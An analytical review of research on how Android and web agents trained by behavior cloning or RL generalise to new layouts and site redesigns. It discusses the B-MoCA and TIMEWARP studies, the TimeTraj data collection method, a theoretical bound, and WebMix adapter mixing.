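In *B-MoCA*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) prepared 45 configurations of an Android device, 35 for training and 10 for testing. They varied the positions and sizes of the icons, the wallpaper, dark mode and the language. Changing the language also reorders the apps, because Android lists them alphabetically. The training configurations all used a Pixel 3 phone. The test configurations added three other phones, a tablet, and three new language and region settings.

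Lee and colleagues trained a small network by behavior cloning on 210 human demonstrations, one for each of six tasks in each training configuration. The network took a screenshot of 128 by 256 pixels and output one of 385 actions: 378 tap locations on a fixed grid, four swipes and three navigation buttons. Each location was a separate output, and the image encoder came from photo classification, so the network could probably memorize locations more easily than it could learn to read labels.

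On one task, finding the settings page for adding a language, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time in the training configurations and less than 60% of the time in the test configurations. Test success rose from 23% with 7 training configurations to 53% with 35. If each of the three runs covered the ten test configurations once, those rates correspond to 7 and 16 successes out of 30.

The number of demonstrations also rose, from 42 to 210. Variety is still the more likely cause, because Lee and colleagues asked the demonstrators to do each task as consistently as possible, so extra demonstrations in the same configuration would have been close to copies of the first.

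The remaining gap between training and test performance is weak evidence of layout memorization. The agent struggled most with large visual changes on unseen devices, and training never varied the device.

GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned for the task, also did worse when icons moved. It received a text list of the elements and chose them by number. It completed 55.7% of 131 tasks in a standard configuration, 48.9% when icon positions and sizes were different, and 42.8% when the wallpaper and language were different too. When Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time, icon position had the largest effect.

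GPT-4o's performance probably dropped because some apps were no longer on the home screen and it had to look for them. In one case, it tapped the Walmart icon when trying to open Wikipedia. Memorized demonstrations can't explain this drop, and part of the cloned agent's difficulty could also come from having to look for apps.

GPT-4o could also copy a recorded sequence without any fine-tuning. When the prompt included complete demonstrations, it often chose the last action of a demonstration regardless of how far it had got in the task. The demonstrations raised its average success rate on the six tasks from 41% to 49%, but lowered its success rate on a task in the Wikipedia app from 30% to 20%.

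Lee and colleagues also used RL to train an agent to open Gmail in ten configurations, and it improved in the test configurations too. Another agent, trained to call 911 in a single configuration, learned the task there but failed in a slightly different one. The two tasks differ in length and reward, so the comparison is rough, but the second result is consistent with the idea that RL on a fixed layout doesn't discourage memorization.

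### Six designs of three websites

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Designs 1 to 5 imitate successive eras from about 2000 to 2025, and design 6 is a plain, minimal page. The articles, products and goals stay the same across all six.

The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. In the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and accepts only exact matches. In the newest version of the news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a query. Shop pages average 4.4 interactive elements in design 6 and 34.7 in design 5, which also shows pop-up advertisements.

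The trained agents read the accessibility tree, in which every element has a number, and act on an element by giving its number. A typical action fills element 23 with a search query. Of the 231 goals, 128 were for training and 103 for testing. Each agent attempted every test goal three times, so a score for one design covers 309 attempts.

The table shows success rates in percent. None of these agents trained on design 6.

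| Model | Trained on | Design 1 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | Nothing further | 22.0 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Design 1 | 23.0 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Design 5 | 13.6 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Designs 1–5 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Nothing further | 29.1 | 24.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Design 1 | 14.6 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Design 5 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
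| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Designs 1–5 | 33.0 | 32.7 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing further | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Design 1 | 18.1 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Design 5 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Designs 1–5 | 29.1 | 24.3 | 26.2 |

Training Qwen-3 4B on one design clearly taught it something specific to that design. The version trained on design 1 beat the version trained on design 5 by 9.4 points on design 1, but lost to it by 10.4 points on design 5. Even if design 5 is harder, that can't explain the reversal in ranking. Llama showed the same reversal. The two versions of the Thinking model, which writes out long reasoning, were about equal on design 1.

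Ishmam and Marino conclude that failures increase with the amount of change between designs. Qwen-3 4B fits this pattern after training on design 1, scoring 23.0%, 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on designs 1 to 5. Other cases fit less well. For example, after training on design 5, the same model scored higher on design 2 (18.8%) than on the more recent design 4 (16.8%).

On the unseen design 6, training on five designs beat training on one for every model. Compared with no training, training on five designs raised Qwen-3 4B's score by 6.7 points, or about 7 of the 103 goals, but lowered the Thinking model's by 1.6 points. Llama gained 25.4 points, but it could hardly operate the sites before training, so most of its gain probably comes from learning to operate them at all.

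People completed 97.1% of the goals on every design. This figure understates how much the design affects them, because they attempted most goals on only one design. They repeated only the goals they had failed, and some that the researchers considered hard, on all six.

### Collecting demonstrations on every design

Since recorded clicks rarely fit a redesigned site, training on six designs normally requires six sets of recordings. Ishmam and Marino avoid most of that work with a method called TimeTraj, which has people write plans instead:

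1. Language models draft a plan from the goal and its correct answer.
2. A person tries the plan on one design, adds checkpoints, and keeps the wording independent of that design.
3. GPT-5 follows the plan on every design. At each step it writes its reasoning, its plan, notes to remember, and an action.
4. An automatic judge keeps the runs that end with the right answer.

With human corrections, 757 of 768 runs (98.6%) were usable. In a small trial without them, only 60% to 70% succeeded. A high success rate keeps the data balanced, because a teacher that failed more often on some designs would give the student fewer examples of them. In a test on 20 goals, correcting a plan took a person 27 seconds per goal, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds for ordinary recording.

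A possible drawback of the method is that GPT-5 had the plan and the correct answer, which the student will not have. If GPT-5 uses this information to go straight to the right page, its written reasoning may not teach the student how to find that page.

### A mathematical argument for more designs

Ishmam and Marino also prove a bound on the loss for a new design. Suppose that the k training designs are independent random draws from all the designs a site might have, and that each supplies M training steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model θ that training could produce satisfies

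L_new(θ) ≤ L_train(θ) + B √(ln(4|Θ|/δ) / (2kM)) + B √(ln(4|Θ|/δ) / (2k)).

Here L_new is the expected loss on another design sampled in the same way, L_train is the training loss, B is the largest possible loss on one step, and |Θ| is the number of possible models.

The middle term comes from having a limited number of steps and shrinks as the total, kM, grows. The last term comes from having a limited number of designs, so collecting more steps on the same designs doesn't reduce it. This fits the worry about memorization, since only testing on a new design can show that a model has memorized the old ones. Going from one design to five multiplies the last term by 1/√5, a cut of about 55%.

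The bound is far too large to predict anything about a real agent. For a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters, ln |Θ| ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁰. With five designs, the last term is about 67,000 times B, although no loss can exceed B. The bound rules nothing out until there are around 22 billion designs. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the constants are very large, that real designs are not independent draws, and that the bound concerns the loss, not the success rate.

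Their second result concerns one particular new design, u:

L_u(θ) ≤ min_v [L_v(θ) + disc(u, v)].

The minimum runs over the training designs v, and disc(u, v) is the largest difference between any possible model's losses on u and v. An agent that does well on a training design will also do well on a new one if the two are similar enough by this measure. Nobody can compute disc(u, v) before collecting data on the new design, so the result gives a reason why similarity should help but can't be used to predict how much.

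### More designs or more data?

The experiment with five designs doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. Each design contributed about 128 runs, so training on five designs used about 640. With the same number of passes through the data, the model also received five times as many updates as it would have with one design.

The published scores allow a rough check. An agent trained only on design 1 already knows design 1, so adding four other designs can't help there by making the layout less unfamiliar. If its score on design 1 rises anyway, the extra practice is the likeliest reason. The table compares that rise with the rise on the unseen design 6, in percentage points:

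| Model | Single design it replaces | Gain on that design | Gain on unseen design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | Design 1 | 8.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Design 5 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Design 1 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Design 5 | 14.3 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Design 1 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Design 5 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

On average, training on five designs instead of one added about 12 points on the design the agent already knew and 13 points on the new one. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to unfamiliar designs. Only Qwen-3 4B, after training on design 1, gained much more on the new design than on the familiar one. This comparison isn't conclusive, because variety could also help on a familiar design. The test goals were new, so an agent that had memorized whole sequences of actions for the training goals would fail them even on pages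 it knew.

Results from plain behavior cloning, which trains only on the actions, also suggest that more designs and more data together are not enough. Qwen-3 4B averaged 20.4% without training, 19.5% after training on design 6 alone, and 18.5% after training on all six designs. The Thinking model improved from 8.6% to 12.6% when it trained on six designs instead of one, but Llama fell from 3.3% to 0.3%.

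The plain-cloned Qwen-3 4B also shows no sign of having specialized in design 6, the only one it trained on. It scored 18.1% on that design and averaged 19.8% on the other five.

Ishmam and Marino point to another experiment, in which training on one design, Design 6, stopped helping as the sample grew, while training on all six designs kept helping. But the agent trained on Design 6 learned only actions, while the agent trained on all six also learned GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes. Design 6 supplies only about a sixth of all the runs, so any sample larger than that has to repeat some of them, and this repetition alone could explain why the gains stopped.

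They also report that training made results more consistent across designs. Without training, Qwen-3 4B solved 75.3% of the goals on at least one design and failed them on at least one other. After training on all six designs, the share fell to 63.8%. Luck alone could produce the first figure. If the agent had a 20.4% chance of solving any goal on any design, and made one attempt on each, about 75% of the goals would have mixed results. The same calculation gives about 94% for the trained agent, whose average success was 37.7%. Its actual share is much lower, so its results depended more on the goal and less on chance.

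A cleaner experiment would assign each of the 128 training goals to one of the five designs, then compare an agent trained on those 128 runs with one trained on the same goals in a single design. The published runs already contain all the data this would need.

### What the teacher's notes contributed

Training on GPT-5's full responses made a much bigger difference than adding designs to plain cloning. With all six designs in both cases, it raised the average for Qwen-3 4B from 18.5% to 37.7%. Ishmam and Marino also trained this model on every combination of the three kinds of text, always together with the actions, and tested it on design 6:

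| Text added to the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Memory notes | 25.2% |
| Reasoning | 25.9% |
| Plan | 29.5% |
| Reasoning and memory notes | 30.7% |
| Reasoning and plan | 32.4% |
| Memory notes and plan | 35.9% |
| All three | 38.5% |

Averaged over the combinations, the plan added 7.8 points, the memory notes 4.8 and the reasoning 3.4.

The notes probably help because the agent sees the current page and its own earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. An agent that writes only actions therefore cannot carry a fact from one page to the next. For one test goal, the agent must find which of two plane crashes killed more people, and the two numbers are in separate articles. Adding all three kinds of text raised the success rate on tasks that span several sites from 21.7% to 49.3%. This limitation of plain cloning is unrelated to layouts, but it could hide a benefit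 from training on more designs.

A written plan might also help an agent handle a new design. An instruction such as "search for the article and open the first result" applies to every design, even though the search box's number changes. The ablation probably doesn't test this idea, because its best score is the same as that of the agent trained on all six designs, which suggests that design 6 was in the training data.

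Some of these scores are also unstable. The model trained on actions alone scored 23.3% here but 16.5% on the same design in the main comparison, while the model trained on reasoning and actions scored 25.9% here and 32.7% there. If the training data were the same, models trained in nearly the same way can differ by about seven points, which is as much as training improved Qwen-3 4B on the unseen design.

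### What kind of memory is this?

The agents trained on these six designs read text and never output coordinates, so their failures are not evidence that they remembered screen positions. The agents could instead have memorized element numbers, the order of the list, or a sequence of steps.

An agent can memorize element numbers much as it can memorize coordinates. In the published examples, the numbers follow the order of the page's code, so a search box in the header could have the same number on many pages of one design. An agent could then learn to output "fill element 23" by rote, and a redesign would give that number to something else. Renumbering the elements at random without changing the page would reveal this habit, as would counting how many wrong actions use the number that the target had in the training design.

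It is just as plausible that the agent memorized a sequence of actions. On most designs it can type into the search box immediately, but on the newest news site it must click the icon first. An agent that has only practiced typing immediately may try to do the same there.

Forgetting is another possible explanation for Qwen-3 4B's results. Its success rate on design 5 fell from 18.8% to 9.7% after training on design 1, so it lost some general ability or stopped using it. Forgetting can't explain Llama's results in the same way, since Llama had almost no ability before training.

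Ishmam and Marino tested screenshot agents on the six designs but did not fine-tune any. Qwen-3 VL 8B, reading screenshots with a numbered mark on each element, scored 2.6% on its worst design and 21.4% on its best. With the accessibility tree, its scores ranged from 19.4% to 27.5%. A change of design can therefore strongly affect a screenshot agent even when it has never trained on the site. It is still unknown whether training on several designs would reduce this effect.

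### Combining what was learned on older designs

When a site changes, a developer could continue training a model on the new design, but this can make the model worse on the old one. Ishmam and Marino trained two models on design 6 and then on design 1, and both became worse on design 6.

Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, propose keeping what the model learned about each design separate. Their system, WebMix, trains a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for each known design. When it meets a new one, a program crawls up to 25 pages per site, and a language model summarizes them in a short manual. A small network called the router reads a numerical encoding of the manual and gives each adapter k a weight c_k. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The adapter for the new design is the weighted sum

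ΔW_new = Σ_k c_k ΔW_k,

where ΔW_k is the change that adapter k makes to the model's weights. The agent needs no demonstrations on the new design and no further training.

The table shows success rates in percent on the same three websites. These scores are not directly comparable with those above because the base models (Qwen-3.5 4B and Llama-3.1 8B) and the browser software differ from those in the earlier study.

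| Training | Qwen, design 1 | Qwen, design 5 | Llama, design 1 | Llama, design 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| One LoRA adapter, the other five designs | 26.5 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| WebMix, the other five designs | 30.4 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| One LoRA adapter, the tested design only | 27.5 | 23.3 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| One LoRA adapter, all six designs | 26.9 | 24.3 | 20.1 | 17.8 |

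In all four comparisons, ordinary adapters trained on the other five designs came within 1.3 points of those trained on the tested design itself. This is encouraging for developers who can't record new demonstrations after a redesign.

These results also complicate the explanation based on quantity. Training on all six designs used about six times as many runs as training on the tested design alone but changed the score by only −0.6 to +1.9 points. In the earlier study, adding four designs raised scores on a familiar design by 9 to 18 points. The smaller effect here may be due to LoRA, since Ishmam and Marino found that LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16 did clearly worse than training every weight. That finding also makes it more plausible that the rank-8 training in *GUI-Perturbed* failed because the rank was low.

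If the amount of training data matters little in this setup, variety may explain more of the success on an unseen design. But Ishmam and colleagues do not report how an adapter trained on one design performs on another, so it is unclear how much the other four designs contributed.

WebMix beat the ordinary adapter on the unseen design every time, but only by 1.6 to 3.9 points, or 5 to 12 attempts out of 309.

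The weights that the router assigns to adapters suggest that WebMix works mainly by finding the most similar known design. For design 1, the router gave 81% of the weight to the adapter for design 2 and 17% to the one for design 3. Unlike domain randomization, WebMix keeps layout-specific knowledge and selects what is likely to fit, so it depends on having a similar design in its collection. Ishmam and colleagues note that they have not compared WebMix with the best single adapter or with an equal mix of all adapters. Either comparison could show that the router adds little for redesigns.

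The gains were larger when a whole type of website, such as the shop, was missing from training. WebMix then averaged 33.8% with Qwen and 15.8% with Llama, compared with 25.4% and 8.3% for one ordinary adapter. In this test, however, the manual contained more than a description of the pages. The untrained model first attempted one training task on the new site, and the manual's writer also saw a reference procedure for that task with the answer removed.

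Much of this gain seems to come from how WebMix trains its adapters. While an adapter learns one site, WebMix penalizes changes to the original model's probabilities for recorded responses on the other sites. Removing this penalty lowered Qwen's average by more than 7 points, which eliminates most of WebMix's lead over the ordinary adapter. The average fell by 4.6 points without the manual.
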